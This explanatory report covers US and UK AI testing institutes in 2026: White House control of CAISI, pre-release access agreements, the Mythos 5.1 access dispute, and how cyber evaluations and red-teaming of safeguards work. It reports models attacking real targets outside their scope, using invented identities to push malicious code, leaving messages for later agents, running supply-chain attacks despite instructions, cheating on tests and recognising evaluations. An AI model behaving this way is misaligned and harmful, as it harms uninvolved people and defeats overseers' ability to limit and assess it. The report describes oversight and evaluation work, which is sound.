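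None of the Force's four leaders comes from the Commerce Department. But its reported tasks don't include testing models, which a coordinating group of senior officials with other full-time jobs could hardly do. The Force therefore takes over much of CAISI's political role and leaves it the technical work. How well the two work together depends on whether Clayton asks for CAISI's results before he talks to a company, which the announcement, as reported, does not require him to do.

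Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that choosing Clayton and Michael frames model safety as a national-security matter, to be decided with executive discretion and secrecy. He said this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's agency does protect consumers, which weakens the objection a little. But Toh's description fits CAISI's history since 2025, and putting the head of the intelligence services in charge makes CAISI less likely to address social harms again.

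### The line to the White House

The White House had been interested in running CAISI since the spring. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters report of 12 October, relays an article by the news site The Information, which cited a senior Commerce Department official. According to that official, about six months earlier Lutnick had invited two White House officials to manage the institute jointly with him, Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. This would have been around April, when Burns arrived and left.

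The Information also reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made decisions on AI, as coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown.

Four weeks later the Associated Press reported a looser arrangement, in which CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to an unnamed White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew about the continuing conversations and wanted anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute. The two reports may describe the same plan at different stages, or the administration may have settled for an informal arrangement after considering a transfer.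 Because the reports cite different kinds of officials and describe a shift in the same direction, the White House was probably taking more control, though the exact arrangement remains uncertain.

Suppose CAISI's testers discover that an unreleased model can break into a power company's control systems. In 2024 they would have told Kelly, and the news would have gone up through NIST to Raimondo. In November 2026 they would tell Raman, who answers to Lutnick, but Kratsios and Cairncross might hear of it first, and Clayton's Force could claim responsibility for talking to the developer. More powerful people would learn of the danger sooner, but it is much less clear which of them would have to act on it.

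Critics of the new arrangement told the Associated Press they feared that the White House might politicise decisions affecting everything from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and that officials might alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Burns's removal gives these fears some support, because the White House chose the institute's head on grounds other than technical skill. CAISI had also stopped publishing its reports on models, but Congress was already asking about that in August, so the reporting line described in November cannot be the whole cause.

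Others thought that being closer to Trump might bring the institute prominence and perhaps more money. It could use the money, since its budget is $10 million a year. The White House's complaint about coordination is also believable. A test result that takes two weeks to get through the Commerce Department may arrive too late for officials to act on it before the developer releases its model.

Both readings could turn out to be true, since an official can get a warning to the president quickly, but the White House can also quickly tell that official to soften it. CAISI's independence was always mostly a matter of custom, although the Associated Press calls it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department. The institute's first director came straight from Biden's staff, and Lutnick rewrote its remit with a press statement. Belonging to NIST did protect it, because that agency's reputation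 rests on measuring accurately whoever is in power. Staff who take instructions from the White House have less of that protection.

The informality also makes White House influence harder for Congress to oversee. When Andy Burnham moved the British institute to the Cabinet Office, his government at least published the change, and Parliament knew which minister to question. If a White House official asks CAISI's staff to tone down a finding, there may be no record of the request, and Congress would have to learn of it from somebody willing to talk.

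## How institutes get access to models before release

The British and American institutes obtain unreleased models through voluntary agreements, which a company can easily leave or interpret narrowly. In autumn 2026 it became clear that an institute outside the United States may need the White House's goodwill as well as the developer's.

### From the agreement to the release

An access arrangement usually begins with a short document containing weak commitments. CAISI signed memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as not legally binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. NIST did not define "major",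 so a company could presumably decide an update was too small to count.

The developer then has to tell the institute that a model is coming. NIST's announcement does not specify how far in advance, but testers need time to reserve computing power, adapt their tests and find specialists with the right security clearance. A company that gives notice a few days before launch has arguably kept its agreement, but the institute will not have time to do much testing.

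The developer then supplies a version of the model, which may not be the version it eventually sells. Suppose a company gives testers a copy, then spends two weeks making the model less likely to refuse questions about software flaws because early customers found the refusals annoying. The testers' findings now describe a model that nobody will use. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) warned that small changes to a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably and override safety features, and that this left institutes open to a "bait-and-switch". This can happen even if the company doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The American agreements partly address the problem by also covering access after release, when testers can check the final product.

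The testing window is the time between when an institute receives a model and when the developer releases it. An institute can learn something useful in a short window if it has prepared its tests. The UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* described UK AISI's results on Anthropic's first Mythos model a week after the company announced it. Short windows are much better suited to questions that testers have asked of earlier models than to unfamiliar dangers.

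Confidentiality rules protect both the company and the government. The model is a valuable trade secret and possibly dangerous, so the company wants limits on who can use it and what they can disclose. The government has its own secrets, so CAISI's newer agreements allow testing in classified environments, where officials can use those secrets without revealing them to the company.

After the tests, the testers report to the developer and to their own government. In 2024 CAISI planned to work closely with UK AISI in suggesting safety improvements to OpenAI and Anthropic. By 2026 specialists from across the American government could take part in the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials from several agencies who work on AI and national security.

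The developer can then release the model anyway. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared this to testing medicines by standards that only the manufacturer had set, with no regulator able to refuse approval. The comparison slightly understates the institutes' role, since they design many of their own tests, but it is right that no regulator can block a release. The company also decides whether testers get a model, when they get it and which version they get.

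### What each depth of access lets a tester conclude

Two institutes can both say they tested a model before release even if they had very different access to it. One may have typed questions into the same interface that customers use, while the other had a copy without safeguards and could read the model's reasoning.

| What the tester gets | What the tester can conclude | What remains uncertain |
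|---|---|---|
| The public interface | How the product responds, and whether its safeguards stop the attacks tried | What the model could do for someone who found a better attack |
| A version with safeguards reduced or removed | What the model is capable of | How easily an attacker could reach those capabilities in the product |
| Visible reasoning | What the model wrote before acting, including whether it appeared to suspect a test | Whether that text reflects what actually caused the action |
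| Internal documents and training data | What the developer already knew, and whether the model had seen the test questions in training | Whether the records are complete |
| Weights | Whether further training brings out hidden abilities, and how the model works internally | How the finished product, with its filters and tools, behaves in use |

To find out whether a model could help someone break into a bank's network, a tester may need access to versions with and without safeguards. If the model refuses through the public interface, that is a good sign for the safeguards but reveals almost nothing about the model's skill. If a version without safeguards then produces a working attack within an hour, the danger depends on how well the safeguards hold, so the tester needs to go back to the protected version and try to defeat them.

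In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute reported that institutes could usually only send prompts through an API, the interface that lets outside software use a model. They could not examine the training data, which made it very hard to judge whether a model had dangerous abilities that nobody had thought to test. American access has since deepened. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, of May 2026, reports that developers "frequently", but by implication not always, provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, which makes capabilities much easier to judge.

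Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, which can help testers tell a mistake from a disregard for instructions. In July 2026 Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task during one of UK AISI's cyber evaluations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated too. But its justifications were invalid, and it frequently attacked even in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. Reading a model's reasoning therefore gives testers better evidence about its behaviour, but they can't assume the reasoning is an honest account of why it acted.

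Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its output. Anyone who has them can run the model, train it further and study its internal workings without the developer's help. Companies have good reason to guard them, because they are what a thief or rival would most want. Neither of NIST's announcements mentions access to weights.

### From Bletchley to the American agreements

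The first access promises were informal, and people soon disagreed about whether the companies had kept them. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the British government obtained a voluntary commitment before the Bletchley summit from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic to give UK AISI access to their latest models before release. In May 2024, six months after the summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute cited press reports that three of the four companies had failed to provide the access UK AISI had requested.

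The Bletchley statement contained no such promise, and its wording was not much help to Britain. In the text the UK government published, governments accepted a role in outside testing of frontier models "developed within their countries". They planned to share the outcomes, if they could do so safely, with other countries where companies would deploy the models. For an American model, this implied American testing and perhaps a report for London. The statement preserved governments' responsibility to protect their citizens from models deployed in their countries, but it gave them no particular means of examining those models.

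Access improved after the complaints. Anthropic let UK AISI test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024, and two months later Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first access agreements with the US institute. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Jackson that the agreement would make the company better at identifying and reducing risks.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST said the purposes of the agreements included voluntary improvements to the companies' products and a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". In 2024 NIST had promised that CAISI would work with its British partners on feedback to developers, but NIST did not mention Britain in the 2026 announcement.

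By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased advanced models. The figure appears to include tests done after release, so it probably overstates how often the institute had early access. Even so, a ceremonial arrangement would have produced fewer evaluations, and the companies had kept supplying models through two administrations and a change in the institute's name.

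### The order of 2 June 2026

Less than a month after those agreements, Trump's order on AI innovation and security set out another route to early access. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May after inviting leading AI executives.

The order concerns "covered frontier models", meaning those whose cyber capabilities exceed a threshold that officials set through classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Trump gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to work out the tests and to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the White House plan, a developer could:

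- ask the government whether a model still under development would qualify;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30-day period ends when the company releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before any public release. Suppose a company plans to give a model to selected banks and software firms on 1 October, so that they can repair their systems, and to the public in December. Officials could have the model from about 1 September. Thirty days is the maximum, so a company that offered three days would still be within the limit.

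The order gives more attention to confidentiality than NIST's announcements do. It provides for rules on nondisclosure, intellectual property, cybersecurity and "insider risk", the possibility that someone with authorised access leaks or steals the model. It also rules out using this plan to create a mandatory licence or to require government clearance before release.

The plan is something of a demotion for CAISI. Trump's order requires the departments to consult the director of NIST but doesn't mention CAISI, and the NSA decides which models qualify. The framework is also narrower than CAISI's own agreements because its threshold covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would fall below that threshold, so CAISI would have to rely on its agreements to examine the model.

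The provision on trusted partners matters most for other countries. It invites developers to choose their early users together with the American government. Its stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, and it does not mention foreign institutes. But an administration that expects to help choose which American companies get a model early is likely to want a say in which foreign governments do too.

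### Why developers cooperate

A company that hands over an unreleased model risks a leak, a delay or an embarrassing finding. But government specialists know things about weapons and espionage that the company's staff don't, and they may find a flaw while the company can still fix it. Clark praised the American institute's "wide expertise" for this reason. Customers are also more likely to believe a test by a public body than a company's own report.

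Some of the benefits are political. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that it was important for testing to happen "at the national level". California was considering a controversial AI safety bill at the time. Altman's statement did not mention the bill, but a working federal arrangement gives a company an argument against separate rules in each state. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Jackson that the institute had a critical role in defining American leadership in responsible AI, a view that suits the interests of an American company.

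Cooperating is also easy for developers because the arrangement requires so little of them. Many evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute that current practice served companies better than it served the public or regulators. The criticism is fair, but an arrangement that companies disliked would probably not have survived without a law requiring it.

Finally, cooperating is safer for a developer than surprising a powerful government. In June 2026 the United States temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users from both. A developer that has seen this happen, to itself or a competitor, has a strong reason to show American officials its next model early. Britain cannot stop an American company from selling its products around the world, so UK AISI must rely mostly on expertise and goodwill, along with whatever influence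 comes from a market of nearly 70 million people.

### The British dispute of autumn 2026

British access looked secure for most of the year. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had been one of only a few organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a version with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to UK AISI while giving access to similar American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. British officials told the newspaper they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among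 American technology companies.

Anthropic's announcement said that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter from Henry de Zoete, the British institute's director, to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US" had the model. He added that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so in early September the institute's loss of access was limited to one Anthropic model.

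The dispute widened on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, relays Politico's report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Sean Cairncross, who heads that office, is one of the two White House officials said to be taking more control of CAISI. A senior administration official said that the models came from American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models.

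A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. According to Business Standard, which carried Bloomberg's article, OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately respond. The evidence for the request is good because an unnamed official on each side supported it, but nobody had confirmed it publicly. The British government's statement did not address the request and said that the institute continued to work closely with the US government and both companies.

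It is less certain that the request explains what happened to Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states flatly that the request led Anthropic to withhold the model. This fits Anthropic's remark about coordinating with the US government, and Politico reported that the company appeared to have complied so far. But neither Anthropic nor the White House has publicly confirmed the connection, and Anthropic could have had its own reasons for starting with American customers, such as the export restrictions it had faced in June. ITPro wrote that Anthropic had declined to submit a model twice in a month, but the reported request does not prove that it withheld a second one.

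The official's claim of a policy covering "every" frontier model is hard to reconcile with British testing of Astra, unless American officials had finished testing it first, which is quite possible. The reports do not always distinguish between a rule that the United States tests first, which would leave Britain less time to test, and a rule that Britain never tests.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the US administration no longer objected to developers giving Britain early access to their models, according to Rozen's summary in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the report.

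The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, publicly confirmed that the institute was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", The Indian Express reported. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he also described working closely with the US government to "retain" access to the most powerful models before release. "Retain" was a careful choice, because ministers had never admitted that Britain had lost access to any model except Mythos 5.1. The Telegraph credited Narayan's own lobbying, while he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

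Narayan's announcement is good evidence that the institute had either resumed testing important models or never stopped. It is weaker evidence about the reversal, because the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google might have supplied its Gemini model, Argon, anyway. Narayan did not list every model under test, so it is unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

### European access to Mythos

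The restriction on Mythos 5.1 also affected the rest of Europe. If no organisation outside the United States had the model, then neither the EU AI Office nor any national institute on the continent had it. June's export restrictions had already cut off foreign users from Mythos 5. Britain had at least seen the earlier models before release, but the group that did was so small that most European governments must have been outside it.

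The EU AI Office's legal powers are of limited help here, because the rules it enforces apply to models that companies put on the European market. If a developer offers a model only to a few American organisations, the office has much less to enforce, even though an attack carried out with the model could still harm Europeans.

### Testing models from other countries

When Bloomberg pressed Narayan on how long the new understanding would last, he replied that a country reliant on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was right to be cautious, because no major AI developer is under British control. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. Britain's institute needs permission from the developer and, in practice, from Washington to test an American model before release. The institute's record did not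 guarantee either permission, although Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

An institute that missed the early tests used to be able to test the model after its public release. This no longer works for the models that worry governments most. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in its Project Glasswing programme, so an excluded institute had no public version to test later. Developers are more likely to restrict models this way if they believe them to be dangerous, which leaves foreign governments less able to learn about those models for themselves.

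Ministers complained and used their connections, and Britain apparently had access back within three weeks of Politico's report. The system arguably worked for Britain, which is a close American ally with experienced testers and a king whom technology executives are happy to meet. A smaller country with a new institute would have less to offer and fewer contacts.

Narayan also used his speech to argue that Britain should develop more technology of its own. The government has committed £1.6 billion to this, with £500 million for British AI companies and £1.1 billion for hardware. The money may eventually strengthen Britain's bargaining position, but it will not help the institute test American models soon.

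Governments at Bletchley described a less demanding option, in which the country where a company develops a model tests it and shares the results. If CAISI tested a model thoroughly and sent the British government a full report, British officials could prepare their defences without having the model. But they would have to trust an institute whose staff reportedly answer to the White House and which is supposed to promote American companies abroad. Taking another government's word would be better than taking a developer's, since that government is not selling the model, but British testers still could not check the result.

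## How institutes test models and what the tests have found

A government that relies on another institute's report needs to know what the testers did, because a finding that a model "can attack networks" may rest on ten attempts against a simulated company with nobody defending it. UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, is a good example because the institute published the design and caveats along with the results in April 2026.

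### One evaluation from start to finish

Testers begin with a question about risk. In their first joint guidance on good practice, finished in July 2026, the institutes advise evaluators to define their objective carefully and choose tests that suit it, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague to test. The Mythos evaluation tested something more specific, roughly whether the model could carry out the rest of an attack alone once an attacker had access to a company's network. If it can, a criminal needs much less skill to do serious damage.

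The testers then need tasks that help answer the question. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. These challenges test one skill at a time, but a real attack may take dozens of steps across several machines. The institute had therefore built The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) with 32 steps, starting with a first look around the network and ending with complete control of it.

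Next, the testers try to draw out everything the model can do, which evaluators call elicitation. A model that fails because it ran out of time or lacked a tool may still have the skill. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, in each attempt on the range. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so the testers expected a larger budget to produce better results. UK AISI later found that raising the budget changes both the scores of individual models and how fast the whole field appears to be progressing.

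A simulated attack is easier to score than an essay because the model either completes a step or doesn't. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. But a score can overstate a model's ability. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. For example, a model that happens to find a file containing the answer gets full marks without breaking into anything. Testers therefore have to study transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, and the institute has published software to help.

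A score of 22 steps is hard for a minister to interpret, so testers compare the model with people. UK AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. Even when testers time real experts instead of estimating, a different expert might be much faster or slower.

Finally, the institute interprets the results. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could, on its own, attack at least small, weakly defended company systems after someone had gained access to the network. The institute would not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems, because the test range had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alerts.

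### Question sets, human trials and attacks on safeguards

Long tasks like The Last Ones are expensive to build, and many evaluations are simpler. In the cheapest kind, testers ask a model hundreds of questions and a program marks the answers, so they can repeat the test on every new model. By December 2025 leading models were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Passing a virology exam is very different from growing a virus, so a high score is mainly a reason to run a more demanding test.

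A human uplift trial measures how much more people can do with a model than without it. Testers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same task, but only one group can use the model. Suppose 10 of 50 novices complete a harmless laboratory procedure using only a search engine, and 20 of 50 complete it using both a search engine and the model. The uplift is 20 percentage points. Because the testers assigned the groups at random, they can reasonably attribute most of the difference to the model.

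Such trials come closest to answering what governments want to know about biological weapons, but they are slow and have to use harmless substitutes for the dangerous work. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported that models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not do before, but it gave no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. The institute's experiments on political persuasion also measure a model's effect on people, in this case changes in their opinions.

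Institutes red-team a model's safeguards to measure how much effort a skilled attacker needs to get help that the developer meant to block. By December 2025 UK AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. But its red team was taking longer to find universal jailbreaks, which are general ways of getting around a model's safety rules. The time needed had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. In May 2026 The Indian Express reported that the team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

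These figures suggest real progress, but hours of expert effort are an unstable measure of safeguard strength because a team with better tools will break the same safeguards faster. In February 2026, UK AISI announced one such tool, an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks.

CAISI has also looked for security flaws in finished products. In 2025 it found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers at first thought that other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but after further analysis they built an attack that worked about half the time.

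### Three runs in ten and six runs in ten

In May 2026 UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as in April, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Ten attempts is a small sample for judging how much the model improved.

A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. The Wilson interval suits small samples. If *p* is the observed success rate, *n* the number of attempts, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, then:

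- centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)
- half-width = *z* ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)

For 3 successes in 10, the interval for the true success rate is about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it is about 31% to 83%, so both versions could have had a true success rate of 45%.

Overlapping intervals alone don't settle whether two rates differ, but a direct comparison also finds no clear difference. If the versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). The institute would need roughly 40 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true success rates were 30% and 60%.

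The newer version was probably better, judging by its results on a different range. It was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had failed there, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

UK AISI also tracks progress with the time horizon, a measure that uses many more tasks. Testers record or estimate how long each task takes an expert, then work out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time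 had fallen to 4.7 months, which implies almost a sixfold increase each year.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. The size of the difference is uncertain because the institute had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The doubling time is better supported than any single model's horizon, since the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out. METR's separate tests of software work imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. But the two organisations test related skills, and neither result shows how models would perform against a defended network.

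### Zero Energy

UK AISI had said in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. It spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's public authority on cyber defence, helped review its security. Nobody planted a route through Zero Energy, whereas The Last Ones contains deliberate weaknesses. The testers told the agents only to gain administrative control of the company's research systems.

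On 1 December the institute announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut its twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July, failed every time.

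| Results published | Model | Range | Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
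| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

About a dozen attempts are enough here to establish that a model that succeeds every time is better at this exercise than one that never does, because the difference is so large. The runs in April and May could not establish whether one version of Mythos Preview was better than the other.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* gave GPT-6.2 Astra's time as just over five hours, which was its fastest run. Its median was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both costs are small for an attack on a company's research.

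The models' methods may matter more than their speed. They formed hypotheses about the network's protections, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. A misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services from the start, although they had no login details. The test therefore showed that they could take over a hardened network from inside, but not that they could break into it from outside.

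### Unsanctioned attacks in July and September

The most troubling result of the year came in late July, when UK AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking. UK AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, both in one run.

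In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the runs within about an hour. Its investigation found no harm, but the institute admitted that in several cases human vigilance had only narrowly prevented it.

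The counts imply that Mythos 5 broke the limits in 9 of its 43 runs, about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, about 3%. Wilson intervals are not appropriate for these figures because they assume independent runs. One agent left behind messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort.

The test's design also contributed. Errors in some prompts led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its limits. OpenAI adds that the prompt named several systems as out of scope but did not explain how the agents could and could not use the internet. These mistakes do not fully account for the behavior, because in some runs an agent did the same thing with all the instructions it needed. The incident is good evidence that models can go beyond their limits without being asked to, though it is not a reliable guide to how often they would.

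In September, UK AISI measured the frequency more carefully, in a simulation that could not touch real systems. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release, again with the cyber classifiers off, and counted completed supply-chain attacks on targets outside the scope of the task. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). After the testers rewrote the instructions to state clearly that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval.

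OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) was more favourable. It described Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and reported about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both findings can be true, because OpenAI's figure is an average over ordinary work, while UK AISI tested situations in which earlier models were known to go wrong. Completing an attack also requires skill as well as willingness, so part of the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% may come from Astra being better at hacking, though the risk to a potential victim depends on both.

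### How far behind the Chinese models are

CAISI's published assessments of Chinese models mostly compare them with other models. According to NIST, President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. In its first such evaluation, in 2025, CAISI found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind the best American ones. In November 2025 it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, on cyber skills, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. It judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but still behind the leading American models.

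DeepSeek V4 Pro became the best Chinese model in CAISI's tests in April 2026. CAISI used nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in five areas, as Hong reported in Digital Today. The model performed at the level the best American models had reached about eight months earlier, and its strongest results were in mathematics, software engineering and natural science, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

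A single overall figure can hide differences between skills, however. UK AISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, only on cyber tasks and found them comparable with leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. The British result does not contradict CAISI's figure, because the two institutes measured different things. In July they jointly found that Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, also trailed the leading American models on cyber skills.

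The lag matters because these are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can add filters to a model on its own servers, but it cannot control copies on other people's computers. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027. If so, the Zero Energy runs, in which OpenAI's safeguards were off, show what attackers may be able to do fairly soon.

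### What the tests can miss

Testers now run the leading American developers' models for days, with tools and without safeguards. The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 complaint that testers could do little more than send prompts is therefore largely out of date, at least for those developers. Testers still don't have access to training data. In May 2026 The Indian Express reported that the British institute's researchers received no information about how the top models were trained.

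Institutes have made some progress on products that change after a test. They have examined the newer version of Mythos Preview, and CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent after its release. But they cannot repeat every test after every update. The Ada Lovelace Institute's doubts about red-teaming as a way to study discrimination still apply, at least in Britain, where bias is now outside the national institute's remit.

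Short testing windows remain a problem. UK AISI had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Twelve runs at the median length add up to nearly eight days, so the testers must have run several at once, which they could do because the range was ready. France's institute advises evaluators who are short of time to identify which results would change a decision, and to start with light tests that show where to look more closely.

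Another difficulty is that models increasingly recognise tests. In April 2026 UK AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) on its own research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. A model that knows it is being tested might behave better than usual, making the results too reassuring, or attack more freely because it thinks nobody can get hurt, making them too alarming. UK AISI named this problem as the main limitation of its September report on Astra.

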